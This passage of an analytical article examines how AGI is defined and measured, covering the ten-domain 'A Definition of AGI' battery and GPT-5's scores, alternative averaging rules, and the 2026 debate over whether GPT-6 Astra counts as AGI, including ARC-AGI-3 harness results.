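| Rhythm | 1 | Repeating a rhythm or continuing a beat | 0 |
| Musical judgment | 1 | Finding what is wrong in a version of the 20th Century Fox fanfare | 0 |

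A model gets 2 points for perception if it is proficient in at least one of five tasks, and 4 if it is proficient in all five. To count as proficient in image recognition, it needs more than 85 percent on ImageNet and 90 percent on a companion set that includes drawings and sculptures. The paper doesn't specify whether a model gets one guess per ImageNet picture or five. Microsoft's 2015 system would pass the ImageNet part if allowed five guesses, because it scored about 95 percent that way, but it would fail with one guess, where it scored about 78 percent.

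The hardest perception task is noticing when a video is physically impossible. A model must score more than 85 percent on the IntPhys 2 benchmark. Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, wrote in AI Frontiers that the best models in October 2025 did only slightly better than chance on it. No model of that time could therefore have earned all 4 points for perception.

The scoring for visual reasoning is even stricter, since a model must score above 80 percent on each of five benchmarks to get any points. Khoja reports that GPT-4o scored 43.8 percent and GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent on part of one of them, a spatial reasoning test called SPACE. GPT-5 got no points for this large improvement. People average 88.9 percent on the same questions, so a model could also pass and still do clearly worse than the average person.

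For speech recognition, the pass marks are the word error rates of paid online workers whom Baidu tested in 2015, which were 5.83 percent on the clearer LibriSpeech recordings and 12.69 percent on the harder ones. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 beat both by a wide margin in 2020, so a program that could only transcribe speech would have met the pass marks for 4 of the 10 points in hearing. The harder recordings also seem a poor test of noisy audio, which the paper describes as speech with traffic, pub noise or several people talking, because LibriSpeech consists of people reading books aloud.

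Other tasks have no target score. To grade a model's voice, someone asks it to say a sentence such as "Wait, you mean the tickets were free this whole time?" and judges whether it sounds robotic.

Visual generation is odd to include in a human test, because most educated adults could not draw a realistic golden retriever, let alone make a video of one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a person needs tools to turn a complicated mental image into a picture. They count the result as a rough measure of imagination, which they consider part of general intelligence.

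Seeing and hearing also affect other domains. Eight of the 10 points for working memory involve images, sound or combinations of modalities, and GPT-5 earned only 2 of them. It earned both points for text, as GPT-4 had. In reasoning, 2 of the 4 points for induction depend on seeing the puzzles, which are Raven's matrices (grids of patterns with one piece missing). Khoja reports that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a test of this kind when given a written description instead of the image, enough to outscore most people.

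### Where GPT-5 improved and where it didn't

GPT-5's scores are uneven across abilities. It gets 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 10 of the 20 for vision and hearing and none of the 10 for long-term memory storage.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Of these, 12 points came from vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that use them, 11 from knowledge, language and mathematics, and 7 from reasoning. Many of those 12 points reflect new kinds of input, because Hendrycks and colleagues graded a version of GPT-4 that accepted only text. OpenAI later released a version that could read images.

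GPT-5 was still missing 43 points, 23 of them in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where it scored the same as GPT-4. For example, neither model earned any of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (invented facts). To earn them, a model must answer SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without searching the web and hallucinate on fewer than 5 percent of the questions. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers, while Anthropic's Claude models did much better.

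To test memory storage, the tester gives the model something new, such as a phone number, a short story or a face with a name, and asks about it in a new session after the equivalent of 48 hours of other experiences. A model whose weights stay fixed after training keeps nothing from one session to the next, however much it learned in training, unless other software saves it.

It is less clear whether GPT-5 took the tests as a single system. Hendrycks and colleagues used its "Auto" mode, which chooses between a fast model and a slower one. They do not say which model produced the speech and images. If OpenAI's software passed those tasks to other models, some of the 57 points would not count under a rule requiring one named model to take every test without help.

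### Strengths that hide weaknesses

*A Definition of AGI* describes "capability contortions," in which developers use a system's strengths to make up for its weaknesses. The main example is a long context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If a programmer gives a model an entire codebase at the start of each session, the model will seem to know the project, but it is using working memory in place of long-term memory. This takes more computation as the material grows, can overload the model's attention, and fails for work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience. The paper instead suggests adding to the network a small module whose weights keep changing as the model has new experiences.

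Web search is the other example. A model that looks up a fact is less likely to invent one, but search doesn't make the model's own recall more reliable, and it can't retrieve a private conversation that nobody saved. The paper therefore requires graders to turn off external tools for the tests of memory storage and hallucination. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework instead tests a system with its built-in tools and gives people the same ones.

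Both approaches are reasonable, since turning off tools helps an engineer find out what is missing, while a customer mostly cares whether the whole product remembers last week's instructions. But it is hard to decide what counts as an external tool. Some assistants write notes about a user and load them into later sessions. The paper names internet search as an example of a forbidden tool but does not mention saved notes. A grader who allowed them might give a model several of the 10 points for storage, and one who did not would probably give it none.

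### What one zero does to the total

GPT-5's score of 57 is the arithmetic mean of its ten domain scores, which add up to 570 when expressed as percentages. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would be 0 because one of the scores is 0. Taking the lowest score as the total would also give 0.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it, and they recommend reporting all ten scores beside the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. That comparison fits the minimum or the geometric mean better than the sum they chose.

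Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a family of averages that covers all of these rules. For n domains with scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and when p is −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. If there were only two domains and a system scored 90 and 10, the average would be 50, the geometric mean 30 and the harmonic mean 18.

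Instead of picking one value of p, Fourati averages the results over all values from −1 to 1:

AGI_AUC = ½ ∫₋₁¹ AGI_p dp

"AUC" stands for area under the curve. A system with equal scores in every domain gets the same result for every p, so its AUC equals its ordinary average. The more uneven the scores, the further the AUC falls below the average.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
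| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 7 | 24 |

Fourati uses 58 for GPT-5 instead of the published 57, which makes little difference. The exact geometric mean is 0, but Fourati gets 16 by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down. The result depends on the number chosen. With the published scores, replacing zeros with one millionth of a point would give a geometric mean of about 10, and replacing them with one point would give about 39.

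The measure is also very sensitive to small improvements in the weakest domain. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent on memory storage and matches GPT-5 on everything else. Its ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60, its geometric mean from 0 to 54 and its AUC from about 24 to about 54. A large jump is reasonable because some memory is much more useful than none, but it is hard to argue that this modest improvement closes more than a third of the remaining gap to AGI.

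Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's ARC-AGI-2 scores, which were between 10 and 18 percent depending on the version, are much closer to its AUC of 24 percent than to its average. This is weak evidence, because a share of puzzles solved and an average over ten domains are different quantities. The two also don't match for a later model. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, but OpenAI offers it without audio, so it would get 0 for auditory processing. Its AUC would be below 40 percent even with perfect scores in the other nine domains.

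Applying the stricter averages within domains lowers the scores further. GPT-5's 60 percent for auditory processing falls to nearly 0 because the model has no points for phonetic coding, rhythm or music. Fourati concludes that even 24 percent is optimistic. Another reading is that the result depends on how finely someone divides the tasks. By the same rule, an adult with normal hearing but no sense of rhythm would score 0 for auditory processing, and a deaf adult would score 0 for general intelligence. A rule that gives people these scores is too strict for a definition based on human intelligence.

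### The weights and the graders

Equal weighting is a choice, as is the type of average. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which a model can learn most easily from web text, together have 30 percent of the weight. GPT-5's score would fall to about 47 if these three counted as one domain, and rise to about 66 if each had double the weight.

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights would be reasonable and say they chose equal ones to emphasize breadth. They also chose not to favor reasoning because, although people's scores on reasoning tests are good predictors of their scores on other mental tests, this may not hold for AI systems. If nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine, equal weights avoid favoring some without evidence, but the total is no less arbitrary.

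Human graders can also disagree. The paper says its descriptions and examples are clear enough for people to grade a system themselves, publish their scores and let others judge whether the grading was reasonable. That works for discussing a model's strengths but less well for a forecasting question, because two honest graders could easily differ by a few points on whether a voice sounds natural or a caption is good enough. Outsiders also cannot fully reproduce the original scores, since the authors keep their two sets of Raven's matrices private.

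The tasks are in English, and many are American. The general knowledge tests rely on Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit, and one task is to supply the next word of "White Christmas." Hendrycks and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that others adapt the battery to different languages and cultures. The effect on GPT-5's total is probably small, because it earns nearly all the points for knowledge, but a high score would be weak evidence of how well a model serves a Yoruba speaker.

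### Human tests given to machines

The same test can measure different things in people and machines. Repeating a list of words is hard for people because they can hold only a few items in mind at once, but a language model can copy the list from its input. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned full points for text working memory, though a very simple program could pass some of the same tasks.

The paper tests how quickly a system can name objects with the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "red" printed in blue and have to name the color of the ink. They respond more slowly than when the word and the color match, because reading the word is automatic. The paper requires this delay to be less than 90 milliseconds. A program that checked the color of the pixels and never read the word would have no delay, so it could meet this requirement without being able to name objects.

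Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this objection. They treat Raven's matrices as a direct test of finding abstract rules, not as a sign of overall intelligence. They also test many narrow abilities separately, so that a system cannot pass a test of one ability by relying on another. They refer readers to published discussions of the underlying theory's strengths and limits, but do not set out the criticisms. The theory's ten or so broad abilities are a sensible checklist of what people can do, but, as with the general factor, a machine's abilities need not follow the human pattern.

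### Who would score 100

Few well-educated adults would get full marks. On Raven's matrices, a system gets all the points if it reaches the 90th percentile of people and half if it falls between the 50th and the 90th, so a graduate who did better than 80 percent of people would lose 2 points. The mathematics tasks include competition geometry and multivariable calculus. For full points in science, social science and history, a system needs the top grade on two Advanced Placement exams in each area, which often means scoring at about the 80th percentile of the students who take the exam.

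Hendrycks and colleagues reply that 100 percent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the areas tested, not anyone with a college degree. This is a higher standard than the definition suggests, since "a well-educated adult" sounds like a typical one. The paper doesn't report any person's score on the whole battery. If a typical graduate scored 80, GPT-5 would be 23 points behind that graduate, though it is 43 points short of 100. Giving the battery to a few hundred graduates would show how they typically score and provide a human baseline for the total.

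### Khoja's forecast and the results of 2026

In AI Frontiers, Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. The choice of average matters much less at this level. The battery awards whole points, so a model scoring above 95 has lost at most four. Its lowest domain score is therefore at least 6 out of 10, and its geometric mean is at least 95.

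A straight line through the two published scores gives nearly the same date. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would reach 96 in about October 2028. But two scores are a poor basis for a trend, and more than half of the missing points are in domains where scores did not improve.

Khoja instead considered the gaps individually. He expected ordinary research and engineering to close most of them, partly because scores were already rising. On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, GPT-4o had scored 38.8 percent and GPT-5 scored 59.7 percent; the pass mark was 90 percent. He thought hearing had improved slowly mainly because large AI companies gave it low priority. He believed only long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough, which he compared in size to the arrival of the first reasoning models in 2024.

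Reasoning has since improved about as he expected, or faster. The paper relates its 1-point test of adaptation, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning, to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, both models scored below 1 percent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). But GPT-5 was missing only 3 points in reasoning, so a perfect score there would have raised its total to just 60.

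Progress in vision is harder to judge. Astra solved only 27.5 percent of the counting questions in HumanSightBench, even with three tries at each. That benchmark favors questions that are difficult for models, but counting people in a picture is also one of the spatial scanning tasks, and a model must be proficient at all of them to earn the point.

There is little sign of the breakthrough in memory. Forrester, a consultancy, wrote in September 2026 that AI models still did not adapt to a user's preferences over months. This is an opinion, not a test result, but the framework includes a very similar task, in which a model must follow a user's stylistic preferences a week later without a reminder. Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 also depended partly on software that kept its earlier reasoning available, similar to the workarounds Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

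In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so anyone who wants to check the forecast would have to grade a newer model themselves. Astra has no audio input, so it would lose all 10 points for auditory processing, 2 for auditory working memory and 1 for a memory task that combines sights and sounds. It could therefore score at most 87. A company could solve long-term memory and still fall short of Khoja's threshold if it released its best model without audio input.

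## The 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

Four professors and two technology executives claimed in 2026 that AGI had arrived. Neither group ran a set of text, vision and audio tests on any one system. The professors argued from several kinds of evidence about language models in general, while the executives discussed one model, GPT-6 Astra, and named no test.

### The argument in Nature

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that AGI has arrived in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They work at the University of California San Diego, in fields that include philosophy, machine learning and linguistics. According to Johnson, who described the comment for the university, they take general intelligence to mean strong performance in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. They use three tiers to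 judge machines' intelligence the way people judge one another's, from accumulated evidence rather than a decisive test.

| Tier | Evidence | Do leading language models meet it, in their view? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
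| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed, and few people meet it |

Chen compares models with one person, not all experts combined, and concludes that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too. By this standard, a general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, master every task, work like a human brain or exceed human ability. It doesn't need a body either. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Models invent facts, but this doesn't rule out general intelligence, since people have false memories and biases.

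This standard avoids the common mistake of demanding more of a machine than of any person. But most people would fail the expert tier, so passing it can only be extra evidence, not a requirement. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also count the people in a photograph, but it is less safe to infer basic abilities from expert ones in a machine. Astra scores far above human experts on GPQA Diamond, yet it fails most of the counting questions in HumanSightBench.

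As Johnson describes them, the first two tiers don't require images or sound, so a text-only model could meet both. The evidence can also come from different models. The Turing test result that Johnson mentions came from GPT-4.5, and the olympiad gold medals came from later models.

The GPT-4.5 result also depended on instructions. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reports that judges took the model for the human 73 percent of the time when researchers had told it to play a particular character, and 36 percent of the time when they had not. The model could pass as human, but someone had to know which instructions would bring out that ability, whereas a person needs no instructions to seem human.

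Learning is a harder problem for the argument. Chen and colleagues say that industry leaders expect things of AI that nobody expects of individual people, including instant learning. But the tasks on which GPT-5 scored zero in *A Definition of AGI* were ordinary, such as reciting a limerick from two days earlier. Defenders could reply that a person with severe amnesia can still be intelligent, which is true, but such a person would also fall short of the paper's standard of a "well-educated adult".

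### The reply from Marcus and others

Nature also published a short response. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI means. The term used to refer to flexible competence in new situations. In a well-known 2007 definition, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which success on a fixed list of tests does not establish.

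Part of the response concerns what models do outside the tests. In medical studies, models kept answering correctly after researchers removed key information, which suggests they were using shortcuts. They also became unreliable after small changes to the questions. This is a fair objection to any battery of tests, and researchers can check whether it applies to each new model. The studies cited date from 2025 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about Astra.

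The other part concerns how models reach their answers. Psychologists once trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons succeeded even with photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude from this that pigeons reason abstractly. Similarly, language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but they gave confident ratings where people withheld judgment because there was little evidence.

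If the internal process is what matters, no score could establish AGI, and no forecaster could use a definition based on tests. The news example doesn't require going that far, because unjustified confidence is a behavior, and a test that deducted points for it would detect the difference. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Chen and colleagues would not accept this as evidence, because they regard profit and efficiency as possible results of intelligence, not part of it.

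### What Brockman and Huang said about Astra

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented GPT-6 Astra to reporters on September 3, 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he said people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model." He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* recounts that when reporters pressed Brockman, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, though he thought it did. Earlier in the year, he had said OpenAI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI.

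Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. He also mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia units, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Huang had earlier told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, in the sense that an AI agent could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. A system could meet that definition with one lucky product. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

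OpenAI did not claim in its launch materials that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares the model with the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is based on autonomous, economically valuable work. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took 75 minutes. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, Astra scored 59.3 percent. These results suggest greater autonomy, but without human scores they cannot show that Astra outperforms people.

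OpenAI's GDPval, a test covering tasks from 44 occupations, comes closer to the charter. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical blog post, points out that OpenAI left GDPval out of both the announcement and the technical report on the model's safety. The omission doesn't show that Astra would have done badly, but it means the launch offered little evidence that Astra meets the one definition of AGI that OpenAI has in writing.

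The same post describes a change in the financial consequences of declaring AGI. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, and under an earlier agreement the payments would have stopped once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. A declaration of AGI would probably have led to a dispute over evidence. In April 2026 the companies agreed that payments would run through 2030 regardless of technological progress, so by September Brockman could offer a personal opinion about AGI without affecting the payments.

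### The AGI Society's comparison

AGI Society, an organization of researchers, responded on September 10 by checking Astra against tests of AGI proposed over several decades. It said that no test is generally accepted, then looked for evidence on each one.

Some tests had results for Astra itself. ARC Prize had run ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI had reported scores for mathematics, computer use, programming and office work. For other tests, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society relied on results from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. The society also found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

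The older proposals it reviewed include the coffee test and the Employment Test, which requires machines to do jobs that people are paid for. It also surveys robotics and self-driving cars. Astra cannot make coffee in a stranger's kitchen without a robot body. Under a definition limited to text, vision and audio, a missing result of this kind doesn't count against it, but a missing audio result does.

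An earlier GPT model's results are some evidence of how Astra would do in Turing's game, but a developer may train a newer model to behave differently. A model trained to say that it is an AI when asked, for example, might do worse. Only a new trial with Astra would show how well it does.

### A proof by a different model

Within days of the launch, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the open question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. A correct proof would be an extraordinary result, close to the third tier in the Nature argument. AGI Society notes that the proof came from an unreleased OpenAI model more capable than Astra. OpenAI then used Astra to translate the proof into a formal language and check it. Other mathematicians still had to examine the result.

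Under a single-system rule, the proof counts for the unreleased model and not for Astra. The proof is even weaker evidence about Astra than an older model's results would be, because a weaker model often cannot do what a stronger one can. Astra gets credit only for the translation and checking, which are difficult but require different skills from producing the proof.

Astra's results don't count for the unreleased model either. If that model can see, read and play unfamiliar games as well as Astra, OpenAI could show this by giving it the same tests. If results from different models could be combined, "OpenAI has AGI" would mean that different OpenAI models can do different impressive things, and the rule should exclude such a collection of specialists.

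### Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet has argued since 2019 that skill at a known task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can give a system that skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. A chess program can beat every living person and still be unable to learn checkers. Chollet instead measures intelligence by how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience. Suppose two people reach the same chess rating, one after 50 hours of play and the other after 5,000. They are equally skilled, but the first learned 100 times as efficiently.

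ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as a system that could learn every skill people can learn, with no more effort than they need. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning with turn-based games that have no instructions, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The benchmark measures whether the player finishes and how many actions the player uses.

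ARC Prize set its human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes everyone who gave up, so it is a stricter standard than the typical participant's performance. ARC Prize also reports that humans can solve all of the games. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* goes further, claiming that every tester solved every game on the first try, which is hard to reconcile with a baseline that counts only those who finished.

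When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37 percent. Six months later, Astra's best-performing setup used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

The comparison counts only actions inside the game. Chollet's idea of efficiency also accounts for what a system learned beforehand, and Astra's training included far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Developers can also practice on the format because some of the games are public, though ARC Prize calculated the main scores on semi-private games. The result is strong evidence that Astra learns new games of this kind quickly, but weaker evidence that it could learn any skill from as little experience as a person needs.

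### Two scores for one model

Astra's headline scores are 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with a harness called the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, the only work Astra keeps between moves is the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and to shorten long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

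ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (percent) | Provider Adapter (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The two headline scores use different effort settings. The gap is 36 points when both harnesses run at maximum effort and 45 points when both run at high effort. The better results also cost less, probably because a model that remembers its reasoning doesn't have to repeat it. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, and the 62.7 percent run cost $26,098.

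The Provider Adapter's handling of the long conversation may matter at least as much as preserved reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter still beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. If the model did little reasoning in the adapter run, there was little reasoning to preserve.

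OpenAI had made the case for these features before Astra's launch. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the company's surprise at how badly GPT-5.6 Sol had done. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and shorten its history.

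Many news reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but those scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

Live Science, citing Fortune, reports that the headline figure also changed before the launch, from 98.6 percent in a draft sent to journalists. The draft figure matches the score at maximum effort in ARC Prize's table, so OpenAI probably replaced it with the highest score from the six settings. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy attributed this and other revisions to "benchmaxxing," or rerunning tests with small changes to get the highest score. The choice of setting added only 1.3 points here, but it could have added 45 on the Standard harness.

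### Where a system ends

Every model needs a software harness to play these games, so a judge always scores the two together. A definition that requires "a single system" has to specify how much of the harness counts as part of that system.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which is also the better choice for comparing companies because the conditions are the same for all of them. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players kept their thoughts between moves and didn't have to rely on notes. The adapter also contains no knowledge of the games, since it uses general features that OpenAI offers to its customers. Under the rule that one named model must work without help from other models, the 99.9 percent score should count, as long as Astra also does the shortening.

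In a third setup, a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs. For the maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no computer or scratch pad. The right comparison would be a person with a laptop, but ARC Prize has not reported that baseline.

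The Standard harness reveals a real weakness. A person who knew they would forget everything except their notes would probably write very careful notes. Astra wrote unusually precise ones, in a compact code of its own, and still lost more than a third of the available score. A forecaster could reasonably choose either harness, but the choice determines whether Astra reaches a pass mark of 90 percent.

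ARC Prize does not consider even the higher score to be proof of AGI. It has held this position since it released the benchmark, before any model did well. In its post, it calls Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI." The benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most problems outside them. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh similarly said that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

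### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus replied to Huang within hours and pointed to a different standard. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

| Subject | What AI must do |
|---|---|
| Films | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions |
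| Novels | Answer questions about a new novel's plot, characters and motives, including what the text only implies |
| Biographies | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations |
| Video games | Learn the basics of almost any new game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
| Law | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| Programming | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
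| Books | Write Pulitzer-level fiction and nonfiction with little or no human help |
| Screenplays | Write Oscar-level screenplays with little or no human help |
| Science | Make Nobel-level discoveries with little or no human help |
| Mathematics | Turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Financially, the bet is good for Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91 percent.

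The bet is open until the deadline. In September 2026, Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria, according to Diario TI. His estimate is not independent, because he has a stake in the outcome. There is some evidence in Astra's favor on two tasks. Its ARC-AGI-3 results show that it can learn unfamiliar games, but these are small puzzle games, and the criterion covers "almost any" video game. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof resembles the mathematics task, but one proof does not show that it could handle any proof. The film task would be difficult to attempt, because Astra accepts neither video nor sound.

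Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, and that independent critics keep raising the standard for AGI. The scoring supports this, because three of the ten tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. A system needs eight tasks to pass, so it would have to match some of the best people in the world in at least one of those fields. Very few people could do even four of the ten, so a system could fail and still be as general as a person.

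### Who picks the battery

Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition of AGI also decides when someone can announce its arrival. An announcement can change a company's valuation or a government's plans, and the people making it often benefit. He proposes asking who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who may revise it, who certifies the result and who can verify that result from outside. Brockman's company built Astra and Huang's supplied the chips. Neither man named a test, so outsiders had nothing to verify.

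He also checked a claim similar to the one in Nature, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He compared it with five families of definitions and one position that rejects the question.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Confirmed |
| Replacement of human labor | Undecided, for lack of evidence |
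| Position on a scale of capability levels | Not confirmed |
| Profile of mental abilities | Not confirmed |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not confirmed |
| Nothing, because "AGI" is not a useful term | No verdict |

The claim that AGI has arrived holds only under the definition most favorable to it. It sounds stronger than it is because the phrase "well-educated adult" comes from a demanding battery of ten domains, while the claim requires only "many" tasks. Almost any capable system can pass if the person judging it may choose which tasks count.

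Aguilera Briones worked alone in selecting and scoring the definitions, and says that others need to repeat the exercise. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025. For skill learning, he cites a competition entry that solved 24 percent of a set of ARC puzzles, and Astra's results have since exceeded that figure. The verdict in that row might be closer today, although ARC Prize, which supplied the definition, still does not apply the AGI label.

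Defenders of the arrival claims can answer that critics choose their tests too. Marcus, for example, helped write the list of ten tasks and the battery in *A Definition of AGI*. Chen and colleagues say they combine conversation, expert problem solving and practical reasoning, as people do when they judge one another, rather than relying on one convenient battery. They have no model to sell, and their main complaint is that skeptics ask machines for things they would never ask of a person.

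That answer is convincing against critics who demand perfection or a Nobel Prize, but less so against Aguilera Briones, because Chen and colleagues drew up their tiers after language models had produced most of the evidence. The Metaculus questions, whatever their faults, date from 2020, when no system could pass them.
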